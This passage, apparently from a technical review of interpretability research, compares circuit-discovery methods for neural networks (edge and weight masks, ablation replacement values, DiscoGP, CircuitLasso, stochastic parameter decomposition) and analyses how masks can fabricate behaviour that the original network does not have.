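The combination took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and was about as faithful. It also kept all four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. EAP alone dropped some of these heads at high sparsity, since each contributes little by itself.

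This test covered one task on GPT-2 Small, so it provides little evidence about large models. Gu and colleagues report no memory savings, and any savings may be small. A component's output has to stay in the list as long as any later component reads it, so removing most edges shortens the list only when some components lose all their outgoing edges. If EAP gives low scores to two redundant edges, Edge Pruning may also fail to recover either, because their switches start nearly closed.

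### Masks over features in Gemma 9B

A mask can cover features instead of edges, which avoids the growth in the number of edges. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training program, trains binary masks over such features in a 9-billion-parameter model from Google.

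Earlier work on feature circuits placed three autoencoders in every layer, which would mean 240 for a model with 80 layers. The Gemma project uses four, spaced about ten layers apart on the residual stream. Everything that later layers receive passes through these autoencoders, so the masks can control all of it. Each feature has a separate mask value at each position in a fixed prompt template, and a removed feature takes its average value at that position. The project uses continuous sparsification to train the masks to reproduce the full model's logit difference.

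The project tested subject–verb agreement, the indirect-object task and two tasks about the output of Python code. On all four, trained masks were more faithful at a given circuit size than integrated gradients, which scores features one at a time. The gap was widest when the model had to predict the result of looking up a name in a dictionary, where integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the performance. One masked circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The report doesn't give how much compute training took.

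The project also tested whether the mask uses features that the full model does not. It drew five random sets of 14 features from a 55-feature circuit for subject–verb agreement and removed each set separately from both the circuit and the full model. Performance fell by similar amounts in both. Removing all 55 features reduced the full model to chance performance. This is good evidence that the model needs those features, although the test covered only one task.

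When a name is missing from a dictionary, Python prints an error that begins with "Traceback". Whether the dictionary circuit outputs a value or an error depends on features that detect repeated tokens, even if the repeated token is not a key. This led to the prediction that the unmasked model would wrongly output a value for a name that appears in the dictionary but is not a key. To test this, the project reversed the dictionary, making the ages the keys and the names the values, and looked up one of the names. Gemma gave "1", the first digit of an age, a probability of 66% and "Traceback" only 8%. The model seems to have the predicted weakness, but the unusual format alone might have caused the mistake. A useful control would be to look up a name that appears nowhere in the reversed dictionary.

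These masks are narrower in scope than edge masks. They show which features matter at four points in the network, but not which heads or MLPs compute them or how one feature leads to the next. They also work poorly when the model only has to carry information forward. On the indirect-object task, for example, each possible name needs its own feature in all four autoencoders, which makes the circuits large.

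### Regression instead of a mask

Yin and colleagues avoid training a mask altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of many components on a set of prompts and predicts each one from the activations that come before it:

$$\min_A \;\lVert X - A^{\top}X\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A\rVert_1 .$$

Each row of $X$ holds one component's activations, and each column comes from one prompt. The L1 penalty sets most entries of $A$ to zero, and a non-zero entry $A_{ij}$ counts as an edge from component $i$ to component $j$. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes.

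Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 small transformers with known circuits. It averaged 3.16 wrong or missing edges per circuit and took 16.3 seconds, compared with 3.61 edges and 33.7 seconds for EAP, and 2.98 edges and 49.1 seconds for a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients. They did not compare the method with a trained mask.

Their largest test used Gemma-2-9B but covered only the features of a single layer, so it did not produce a circuit through the network. They looked for features related to gender that distorted a classifier of people's professions. Finding the candidates took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method that intervenes on the features. Zeroing the features they judged to be about gender raised accuracy on balanced data from 70.8% to 81.5%, while the slower method reached 77.1%.

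CircuitLasso removes no parts of the model while it searches, so removal can't create a mechanism that the original model lacks. However, it can treat correlation as influence. In GPT-2 Small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words such as "himself", a link that Yin and colleagues call spurious. They also acknowledge that mask training offers guarantees that their regression lacks, because it optimizes faithfulness directly.

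### Reading a circuit with a thousand edges

Even if large masks can eventually be trained with little compute, someone still has to work out what the circuits do. Bhaskar and colleagues could not draw the CodeLlama circuits legibly, and they explain only a small, two-head fragment of the few-shot circuit.

In an expression of the form "a op b", where "op" is "and" or "or", head 16 in layer 8 attends from the operator to the token before it, which is the end of "a". Head 24 in layer 10 attends from "b" back to the operator and reads what the earlier head wrote there. Information about "a" can therefore reach "b" in two steps. Bhaskar and colleagues take this to mean that the two heads compute the value of the expression.

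The same attention pattern appears when "a" is a long expression in brackets. In "((True or False) and True) or False", the first head attends from the last "or" to the closing bracket before it. Bhaskar and colleagues speculate that the model predicts the value of the bracketed part, starts the next step and checks the prediction later, so it can work on both steps at once. They say confirming this would require careful interventions.

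There is little evidence for this account. Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, but not what it does with the information there. The value of "a op b" also depends on whether the operator is "and" or "or", and the account doesn't explain how the operator enters the calculation. The calculation also need not involve a guess, because the model may already have evaluated the bracketed part by layer 8. Changing the truth value of "a" in the unmasked model and tracking what head 24 writes at "b" would help decide between these possibilities. The connection between the two heads is only one of the circuit's 1,464 edges.

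## What should replace the parts that a mask removes?

When a mask removes unit $i$, it replaces the unit's activation $a_i(x)$ on prompt $x$ with a value $r_i$. The choice of $r_i$ affects both which units seem important and what the masked network can compute.

| Replacement | Value of $r_i$ | What a removed unit still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[a_i(X')]$ | Its average over the task's prompts |
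| Resampled | $a_i(X')$ for a random prompt $X'$ | Details of an unrelated prompt |
| Corrupted example | $a_i(\tilde{x})$ | Whatever $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ share, plus details of $\tilde{x}$ |
| Optimal constant | A trained constant $c_i^*$ | The same trained signal on every prompt |

### What a mask can exploit

Zeroing a unit removes its constant contribution along with its information about the prompt. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 2, and its input is normally 1, including a constant $-3$ from one unit. Zeroing that unit raises the input to 4, so the neuron fires on every prompt. Training a mask with thousands of switches can select which constants to delete, which is close to training a bias for each component.

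A mean leaves those constants in place, but it can favor the most common answer. If "he" is correct on 70% of the prompts, the averages of the removed units may push the output towards "he", and a circuit could then score 70% without using the name. A balanced dataset prevents this. The mean can also be a value that the unit never takes, such as 0 for a unit that is always $+1$ or $-1$.

Resampled values change with every draw, so training can't fit the mask to any one of them. But these values carry information from unrelated prompts, and the mask may have to keep extra units just to offset its effect.

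When the replacement values come from a corrupted example, they supply everything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. The details that differ can also push the output towards a wrong answer. Bhaskar and colleagues take the names from another example, so the corrupted prompt has its own right answer, which the removed edges can favour. Li and Janson avoid this by using unrelated names with no repetition, so the corrupted prompt has no right answer.

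### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that the network needs. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or create a conflict that never arose in training. They argue that only deletion measures a component's importance.

Their method, optimal ablation, therefore uses the constant that does the least damage:

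$$c_i^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_X\big[D\big(f(X),\, f_{a_i = c}(X)\big)\big],$$

where $f$ is the full network and $f_{a_i=c}$ is the same network with unit $i$ fixed at $c$. They start from the task mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. The loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. The optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt, so any extra loss from zeros, means or resampled values must come from spoofing.

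To measure this extra loss, they removed the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small one at a time on the indirect-object task. The second column shows the loss from the optimal constant as a percentage of the loss from each replacement. The third shows how closely the ranking of components under each replacement matches the ranking under corrupted examples.

| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with corrupted examples |
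|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Corrupted example | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, substituting the optimal constant does about 89% less damage than zeroing. Values taken from corrupted examples do almost as well, but they have the advantage of depending on the prompt.

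For edge masks, Li and Janson train one replacement constant per component together with the switches. ACDC and EAP can't do this because the best constants change with the circuit. At 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, the best circuits with optimal constants had a KL divergence 32% lower than with corrupted examples, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values.

Optimal constants also made the human-found circuit look better. The best learned circuit of the same size had only 29% lower divergence, whereas with the other replacements, learned circuits with fewer edges than the human-found one had 84 to 85% lower divergence. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing had made the human-found circuit look worse than it was. That seems plausible, but training constants around a circuit also repairs it, which might help a wrong circuit too.

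The constants add many trainable parameters. One 768-number vector for each of GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLPs comes to about 120,000 numbers, several times the number of edge switches. A constant is the same for every prompt, but it can push a neuron past its threshold or change where a head attends, and the kept parts may then do something they don't do in the full network. Li and Janson ask how well the model could perform without a component, whereas a circuit is supposed to describe what the model does. A low loss with optimal constants is good evidence that the kept edges carry enough information, but weaker evidence that the full network uses them in the same way.

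### The case for corrupted examples

Bhaskar and colleagues replace removed edges with activations from corrupted examples to keep each component's total input close to what it normally receives. This matters a great deal for small circuits. GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges lead into 445 inputs, an average of 73 each, so a circuit of 390 edges has fewer than one edge per input on average. Zeroing the rest would leave many components with no input at all, whereas corrupted examples still give every component a full set of signals.

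Their claim that this ensures the summed activations stay in distribution is too strong. Each signal in the sum occurs in the full network, but the clean and corrupted signals being mixed may never occur together. Li and Janson call this conflict spoofing. The mixture is still closer to normal operation than an empty input is.

A corrupted example also limits what the circuit has to include. If only the names change, the circuit needs the parts that determine which name the model picks, but can leave out the parts that parse English.

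### The case for zeroing

Yu and colleagues, who developed DiscoGP, want a circuit that can do the task by itself. They object that corrupted activations and means still carry information about the original prompt, so a circuit may succeed with help from the parts that were meant to be removed. They treat zeroing as the strictest test because it removes all of this information. Wang and colleagues had reported that zeroing gave noisy results on the indirect-object task, but Yu and colleagues attribute the noise to the circuits rather than to zeroing.

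Their main evidence is the cosine similarity between each edge's clean signal and its replacement. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Task | Mean | Corrupted example | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| Indirect object | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Factual questions | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

The replacements keep most of the signal, but they may not keep the answer. Even an unrelated sentence gives a cosine of almost 0.6, so much of the similarity has nothing to do with the prompt. At a cosine of 0.996, two vectors of equal length still differ by about 9% of that length, and the information that identifies the name could lie in that difference. If the corrupted names are chosen independently of the original ones, the replacement can indicate that the next word should be a name, but not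 which original name is right.

Corrupted examples test whether a circuit accounts for the difference between two similar prompts. Zeroing tests the stronger claim that the circuit can produce the behaviour with nothing else running, but a mask trained with zeros can also pass this test by adapting to inputs that the real network never receives. Corrupted examples seem the better default for finding the mechanism a network uses, provided suitable pairs of prompts exist. Li and Janson point out that such pairs may be impossible to construct for some tasks, especially broad ones.

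### Joint masks over weights and edges

DiscoGP uses three losses to train Gumbel-sigmoid switches for weights and edges together, and sets whatever it removes to zero. The latest version, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), calls the result a sheaf, meaning a set of edges and weights that preserves the model's behaviour when run in isolation.

The fidelity loss trains the masked network to give the full model's top answer $\hat{y}_i$ on each prompt:

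$$L_{\text{fidelity}} = -\sum_i \log p_m(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i).$$

The completeness loss applies to the complement, whose mask is $\tilde{m} = 1 - m$. If the task has $K$ possible labels, it pushes the complement to give each of them a probability of $1/K$:

$$L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log p_{\tilde{m}}(y_k \mid x_i).$$

With two labels, a complement that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per prompt. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20.

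The sparsity loss adds the average keep probability of the weights to that of the edges:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{|m_\theta|}\sum_{i \in \theta}\sigma(\ell_i) + \frac{1}{|m_E|}\sum_{i \in E}\sigma(\ell_i).$$

Each group has its own average, so in GPT-2 Small the penalty for keeping one edge is about the same as for keeping 2,600 weights. The total loss is $L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$. After training, a search backwards from the output deletes edges that can't affect it and components that have no weights left.

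The next table gives results for GPT-2 Small, averaged over five runs, with every removed part set to zero. In the reflexive task, the model chooses between words such as "herself" and "himself". The factual task covers 12 kinds of fact, such as capital cities, and includes only prompts that the full model answers correctly.

| Task | Method | Edges kept | Weights kept | Accuracy | Complement's accuracy | KL from full model |
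|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | ACDC | 6.48% | 100% | 83.3% | 42.7% | 0.121 |
| | EAP | 4.88% | 100% | 89.3% | 53.9% | 0.091 |
| | Edge mask | 6.62% | 100% | 88.4% | 49.7% | 0.137 |
| | Weight mask | 100% | 3.01% | 97.1% | 50.2% | 0.078 |
| | DiscoGP | 3.88% | 1.58% | 98.5% | 49.9% | 0.074 |
| Indirect object | ACDC | 2.45% | 100% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 0.730 |
| | EAP | 3.48% | 100% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 0.756 |
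| | Edge mask | 2.97% | 100% | 100% | 49.9% | 0.032 |
| | Weight mask | 100% | 1.87% | 98.4% | 57.5% | 0.043 |
| | DiscoGP | 2.03% | 1.79% | 100% | 49.2% | 0.020 |
| Facts (training set) | ACDC | 5.35% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.379 |
| | EAP | 5.92% | 100% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.341 |
| | Edge mask | 2.97% | 100% | 90.4% | 0.7% | 0.039 |
| | Weight mask | 100% | 2.83% | 91.8% | 0.8% | 0.032 |
| | DiscoGP | 2.91% | 2.77% | 93.1% | 0.62% | 0.023 |

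DiscoGP does best on all three tasks, but the comparison with ACDC and EAP isn't entirely fair. Both methods choose edges while the removed ones carry means or corrupted activations, so they can drop edges whose signal those replacements already supply. Testing their circuits with zeros takes that signal away. The 2025 paper also compares the accuracy of ACDC and DiscoGP on the indirect-object task using means as replacements, which would be fairer, and reports 51.6% for ACDC and 100% for DiscoGP. However, ACDC's accuracy and edge count there are the same as in its zeroing result for that task, and its KL divergence and complement accuracy are the same as in its zeroing result for a different task. The ACDC row looks like a copying error, so it can't show how the two methods compare when means are used.

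The edge-mask rows also don't test Edge Pruning as Bhaskar and colleagues designed it. The paper calls Edge Pruning equivalent to DiscoGP without weight masks, but Edge Pruning replaces removed edges with corrupted activations. On the indirect-object task, the accuracy, divergence and edge count in these rows match those that Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 for the edge-only version of DiscoGP.

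Most of the benefit of joint masks seems to come from the weights. When the model must choose between forms such as "foot" and "feet" after a demonstrative and an adjective, the edge mask reached only 56.3% accuracy, close to guessing, while the weight mask reached 94.6% and DiscoGP's joint mask 95.1%. But weight masks can also build new functions in random networks, so it is hard to tell how much of this benefit comes from describing GPT-2 better and how much from the mask's extra freedom.

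On new prompts, DiscoGP's accuracy on the factual task falls from 93% to an average of 78%. The full model answers all of these prompts correctly, so the sheaves have lost facts that the full model can recall. They may have kept the weights that store the training facts and dropped those that store the others. Such a mask would encode particular facts as well as a mechanism for recalling them.

### Training the complement to fail

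The completeness loss is meant to account for backup mechanisms. If a second mechanism outside the circuit can do the task, the complement will still succeed, so training should move that mechanism into the circuit.

The mask can also satisfy the loss without including the backup in the circuit, and may need fewer edges to do so. Suppose an early MLP prepares the token vectors that every later component needs. If the mask keeps this MLP's outgoing edges in the circuit, the complement loses them and fails at almost everything. Its predictions over the candidate labels may then be close to uniform, which satisfies the loss if the probabilities are normalised over those labels.

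The indirect-object circuit found by Yu and colleagues included every MLP layer and more of the early attention heads than the human-found circuit did. Removing its early heads also lowered accuracy much more than removing those of the human-found circuit. Yu and colleagues infer that earlier work had missed essential parts. But those parts may be essential to nearly every task, and zeroing removed parts further favors keeping them. Running the complement on unrelated tasks would test whether they are. If it fails there too, its failure on the original task is little evidence about backups.

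Zeroing makes the complement fail easily, even without a completeness loss. ACDC has no such loss, yet on the indirect-object task its circuit scored 51.6% and its complement 50.6%. Zeroing under 3% of the edges was enough to reduce the model to guessing.

With a joint mask, the complement loses every edge and every weight that the sheaf keeps, so it is also smaller than "everything outside the sheaf". If the sheaf keeps an edge but only 2% of the weights in the component that feeds it, the complement has the other 98% but can't send their output along that edge. Neither network includes that part of the computation, so the complement may fail because of something the sheaf doesn't contain.

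### Speech models

In September 2026, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn recorded speech into vectors. These models don't output class labels, so the researchers trained a small classifier on top. For the full model in the table, training changes only this classifier, while fine-tuning also changes the model's top two layers. In the last column, the model and the classifier both have random weights, and training changes only the mask.

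| Task | Model | Full model | Fine-tuned | DiscoGP circuit | Masked random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vowels | HuBERT | 79.8% | 82.5% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 77.8% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| 24 consonants | HuBERT | 78.2% | 85.5% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1% | 75.7% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Spoken keywords | HuBERT | 97.8% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 78.1% |

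The Wav2Vec vowel circuit keeps 3.1% of the weights and 0.6% of the edges, yet its test accuracy is 30 points higher than the full model's. The researchers suggest that masking removes noisy signals, and that training the mask's switches adapts the model somewhat as fine-tuning does. If the second explanation is right, the circuit is partly a new classifier and can't faithfully describe the original model.

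They answer this concern with the random models, which mostly do worse than the pretrained ones under the same procedure. This shows that pretraining left useful structure that the procedure can find. But a masked random Wav2Vec model classified vowels with 74.3% accuracy, compared with about 7% for guessing and 55.3% for the unmasked pretrained model. On detecting fake speech with Wav2Vec, the masked random model did as well as the masked pretrained one (89.0% against 88.7%). The gap between the masked pretrained and masked random models measures how much pretraining helps the mask, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model was already using the circuit.

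Replacing the trained classifier with a fixed random one barely changed the circuits' accuracy (85.3% for Wav2Vec on vowels). The researchers take this as evidence that the relevant computation happens in the speech model, not the classifier. It also means that the mask can learn a considerable amount, since it can adapt the model's output to an arbitrary classifier.

### Bringing removed parts back in random amounts

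If a circuit works only when other parts are completely absent, putting some of them back should break it. The 2025 DiscoGP paper offers a limited test, in which it merged pairs of sheaves for different grammar tasks and kept everything that was in either one. The merged networks scored between 80% and 100% on each task. In the worst case, accuracy on singular and plural reflexives fell from 100% to 80.3%. Most sheaves therefore still work when some missing parts are restored, though each merger restores only a few percent of the network.

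*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) makes this kind of test part of training. The method also learns its own units. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where piece $c$ reads one direction $v_c$ of its input and writes along one direction $u_c$. For every input $x$, small auxiliary networks predict an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each piece. Training then multiplies the piece by

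$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

A piece with importance 1 is always fully present, while one with importance 0 gets a random strength on each draw, anywhere from absent to intact. The loss compares the output with the original network's and penalises high importances. A piece can therefore have a low importance only if the output stays nearly the same whatever the piece's strength.

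This penalizes the fabricated circuit in the earlier example, where A's signal reaches C only because the mask has removed B and D. If B returns at strength $r_B$, C receives $(1 - r_B)\,a$. When B is almost intact and D almost absent, C receives almost none of A's signal, so the answer disappears and the loss rises.

The method has a different problem with the real mechanism, D. If only D is marked as important, A and B return at different strengths and no longer cancel, so C receives $(r_A - r_B)\,a$, whose magnitude is on average a third that of $a$. To remove this unwanted input, training may also mark A and B as important, although together they contribute nothing in the full network. The resulting circuit is too large, but it includes the route the network uses.

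Drawing each strength independently at random also misses some cases. With 1,000 unimportant pieces of equal effect, their combined strength is nearly always within 2 percentage points of half its full value. A circuit could come to depend on that half-strength background, because training almost never removes all of these pieces or leaves them all intact. A stricter version would search for the strengths that do the most damage. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested their method on small models with known mechanisms, where they could check the pieces it found. Those tests provide little evidence of how well it would work on a large language model.

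## How much can each kind of mask fabricate?

A network with two components is small enough to list every output that each kind of mask can produce. Its input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ starts the residual stream. Component A copies what it reads, so it writes $x$. Component B writes the negative of what it reads. By then the stream holds $x$ plus A's output, so B writes $-2x$. The network's output is the sum of all three:

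$$x + x - 2x = 0 .$$

The full network outputs 0 for every input, so if a masked version's output varies with $x$, the mask has fabricated something.

| Part removed | Replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | Zero | $0$ |
| B | Zero | $2x$ |
| A and B | Zero | $x$ |
| Edge from A to the output | Zero | $-x$ |
| Edge from A to the output | A's output on a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$ | $\tilde{x} - x$ |
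| B's weight for the second coordinate | Zero | $(0,\; 2x_2)$ |

Removing A doesn't change the output, because B then reads only $x$ and writes $-x$. Removing B breaks the cancellation, so the output becomes $2x$. Even the coarsest mask in the table can therefore turn a network that ignores its input into one that doubles it.

An edge mask can cut A's signal to the output while B still receives it. B still writes $-2x$, but only one $x$ is left to offset it, so the output is $-x$. No component mask gives this output, because removing A removes its signal from both B and the output.

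Zeroing one of B's weights stops B from cancelling the second coordinate, but B still cancels the first. Component and edge masks can't do this, because they treat both coordinates alike. A switch on one coordinate of B's output would have the same effect here, since only one non-zero weight feeds that coordinate. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 weights feed each coordinate of an MLP's output, and a weight mask can remove any of them separately.

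The next table counts all the masks for this network, with zero as the replacement value.

| Unit | Switches | Masks | Different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 2 | 4 | 3 ($0$, $x$, $2x$) |
| Edge | 6 | 64 | 5 ($-2x$, $-x$, $0$, $x$, $2x$) |
| Non-zero weight | 4 | 16 | 9 (each coordinate multiplied by 0, 1 or 2) |
| Edge and weight together | 10 | 1,024 | 19 |

Only 26 of the 64 edge masks output 0, as the full network does. Edge masks and weight masks can each produce outputs that the other can't. Removing one of A's weights changes what both B and the output receive, so no weight mask gives $-x$. Masking edges and weights together, as DiscoGP does, gives more outputs than the two separate kinds of mask combined.

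Replacing the signals on removed edges with corrupted activations restricts these outputs. Every edge mask then gives a multiple of $x - \tilde{x}$, which is zero when the two inputs are equal. In any network, if the corrupted prompt equals the clean one, every removed edge carries its normal signal, so the mask can only fabricate a response to the difference between the prompts. Gao and colleagues tried this replacement in early experiments and got good scores much more easily, but they found the circuits unsatisfying. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the circuit can leave out the part that copies the name.

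### Cancellation in larger networks

In a large network, many parts partly cancel each other out. A researcher commenting on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports having seen similar problems when pruning other models, and argues that one can get almost any result from very few nodes by removing parts that matter but cancel each other in just the right way.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) gives an extreme example, for methods that learn their own units by writing a network's weights as a sum of pieces. Take a set of expert networks, each good at one task and unrelated to how the original network works, and make their weights the first pieces. Then define the last piece as the original weights minus all the experts:

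$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c .$$

If a researcher splits a network into one expert per task and a last piece equal to the original network minus all the experts, the pieces add up to the original exactly, and keeping a single expert is enough for its task. But we learn nothing about the original network from the experts, because the last piece cancels them all. Researchers have less freedom to do this with fixed units such as heads and weights, because they can't design the pieces that cancel.

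Gao and colleagues think their masks, which replace removed nodes with averages, are unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They argue that pushing a network into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than help it. That seems right for a mask chosen at random, but training searches for the masks that help. A model with 10,000 nodes has about $2^{291}$ possible circuits of 30 nodes, so there could be many such masks even if they are a tiny fraction of the total.

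### What the training target rewards

Suppose the toy network's task is to predict whether $x_2$ is positive, and $x_2$ is 3 or −3 equally often. Let the predicted probability of "positive" be the sigmoid of the second output. The full network's second output is always 0, so this probability is always 50%.

| Part removed | Cross-entropy with correct labels | KL from the full network |
|---|---|---|
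| None | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.002 | 2.31 |

Training on correct labels strongly rewards removing B, which makes the network solve a task it could not do before. If the mask is instead trained to match the full network's output, removing B is penalised and the faithful answer, 0, is favoured.

The full network's top answer can be as bad a target as the labels. If B's weights are $-0.99$ instead of $-1$, the cancellation is slightly incomplete, so the output becomes $0.02x$ and the network gives the right answer a probability of 51.5%. Its top answer is always right, so training on that answer is the same as training on labels. Removing B raises the probability to 99.8%, which lowers this loss but gives a KL divergence of about 2.2.

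The choice of target matters most when the full network is wrong or uncertain, because all three targets almost agree when it is nearly always right and confident. Cao and colleagues note that other researchers had already used weight masks instead of fine-tuning to teach pretrained language models new tasks. Training a mask on labels to find existing knowledge is much the same procedure, so its success doesn't guarantee that the network already had the knowledge.

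Drori's post shows that a mask trained on labels can get a small language model with sparse weights to solve a nonsense task. The normal task is to continue a sentence such as "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" after a male name. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. A mask that kept about 30 nodes solved this task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the normal task.

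The model probably detects the gender of a name, and the mask connects that signal to two arbitrary words. The nonsense circuit is larger, but a researcher who saw only a 30-node circuit would have no reason to suspect it. Drori doesn't report training on the full model's output for comparison. Training on that target shouldn't produce this circuit unless the full model already tends to continue the sentences this way.

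Even the full network's output is not a complete safeguard, because it can't distinguish masks that give the same output. In the toy network, removing A leaves the output at 0, and so does cutting all six edges. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposes a stricter condition, under which the output must stay the same when removed parts return at partial strength, in any combination. If A returns at strength $r$, the output is

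$$x + r\,x - (1 + r)\,x = 0 ,$$

so A passes and counts as inactive. The mask that cuts every edge fails, because restoring only the edge from the input to the output gives $x$. An L0 penalty would still favour that mask over every other edge mask that outputs 0.

### A readout trained with the mask

If researchers train a readout together with the mask, the readout can do part of the task. Suppose a trained matrix $W$ multiplies the toy network's output. On the full network this achieves nothing, because $W$ times 0 is 0. With B removed, the result is

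$$W(2x) = 2Wx ,$$

which can be any linear function of $x$. The mask contributes one decision, which lets the input through, and the readout learns the rest.

Cao and colleagues train the mask and readout together on correct labels. Their tagging readout is over 180 times the size of the 72-bit mask that tagged words accurately, even if each readout weight is counted as only one bit. It is therefore hard to know how much of the accuracy comes from the mask.

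Training the same readout on unmasked BERT would help answer this, but they compare the mask only with MLP-1 and full fine-tuning. Mallya and colleagues included such a control for image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues avoid the problem by using the network's own output layer, where their masks can delete weights but can't learn new ones.

Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits after training the mask. Scaling can't add a distinction that the circuit doesn't already make, but it can make a weak one look strong. Suppose a circuit chooses between two answers and favours the right one by a logit difference of 0.2, giving it a probability of 55% and a cross-entropy of 0.60. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the probability to 88% and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.13, which meets Gao and colleagues' usual target of 0.15.

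They also rescaled two nodes by hand to simplify their bracket-counting circuit, and they warn that rescaling can hide what a model is doing. One rescaling compensated for removing an attention layer that amplifies an earlier layer's signal. To check that this was harmless, they replaced the later layer's contribution to that signal in the full model with a linear function of the earlier layer's contribution. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they zeroed the later layer's contribution. That contribution was mostly redundant, so this rescaling seems justified.

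Normalisation can amplify a circuit's signal without any trained readout. Drori tested how much this helps by reusing the unmasked model's normalisation divisors in the masked model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss, so amplification had helped keep them small.

### Counting the freedom in bits

One way to compare masks is to count the bits needed to write them down. At Cao and colleagues' rate of one bit per switch, a mask over BERT's matrices takes 72 bits if it switches whole matrices, 55,296 if it switches neurons and 42,467,328 if it switches individual weights.

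This overstates the freedom of a sparse mask, because there are far fewer ways to choose a small circuit than to set every switch freely. To name $k$ units out of $n$ when $k$ is much smaller than $n$, one needs about

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k} \;\approx\; k\Big(\log_2\frac{n}{k} + 1.44\Big)\ \text{bits}.$$

Bhaskar and colleagues kept 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges in CodeLlama-13B when they trained on instruction prompts. Specifying which edges were kept takes about 13,800 bits, or 13 per kept edge, rather than the 3.9 million needed to store one bit for every edge. Weight masks still have much more freedom when measured this way. DiscoGP's indirect-object mask keeps 1.79% of GPT-2 Small's roughly 85 million weights, which takes about 11 million bits to describe. This is about 800 times as many as the CodeLlama circuit needs, although GPT-2 Small has less than a hundredth of the parameters.

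A mask's size in bits limits how much information about the task it can hold. Supermasks need many bits because random weights contain no information about the task. The CodeLlama mask is under 2 kilobytes, so any other task information the circuit uses must come from the frozen weights.

But 13,800 bits is still enough to memorise the training answers. The training set has 3,840 expressions, and each answer is true or false, so the whole list takes at most 3,840 bits. A standard result from learning theory shows how little the count guarantees. If a mask takes $b$ bits to describe and training uses $N$ independent examples, then with 95% probability its accuracy on new examples is lower than its training accuracy by at most

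$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2N}} .$$

For 13,800 bits and 3,840 examples, this is 1.12, or 112 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence against memorisation is that the circuit's accuracy on held-out expressions was close to the full model's.

Masking can create a general rule even when the mask has a low bit count and high held-out accuracy. In the toy network, removing B takes one bit, the minimum, and gives $2x$ for every input, including inputs not used in training. The full network never computes $2x$ at its output.

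Bit counts also treat every mask as a different function, even when several masks give the same output. The toy network's 64 edge masks give 5 distinct outputs, while its 16 weight masks give 9, so the edge mask is less flexible here even though it takes more bits to describe. Bit counts are most useful for comparing masks over the same kind of unit.

### What each choice permits

Edge Pruning replaces removed edges with corrupted activations, trains the mask to match the full network's probabilities, and keeps the network's own readout, so the mask has relatively few ways to fabricate. A weight mask has many more if it is trained on labels, replaces removed weights with zeros, and uses a new readout. The table lists the ways that each choice adds.

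| Choice | Option | Fabrication it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Block, head or MLP | Releasing a signal that another component normally cancels |
| | Edge | Releasing that signal to one component while others still receive the normal total |
| | Neuron | Releasing only some coordinates of a signal |
| | Weight | Building new functions inside a component |
| Relaxation | Fractional switches | Mixing signals in new proportions, until rounding |
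| | Hard switches | Nothing beyond what the unit allows, apart from amplification by normalisation |
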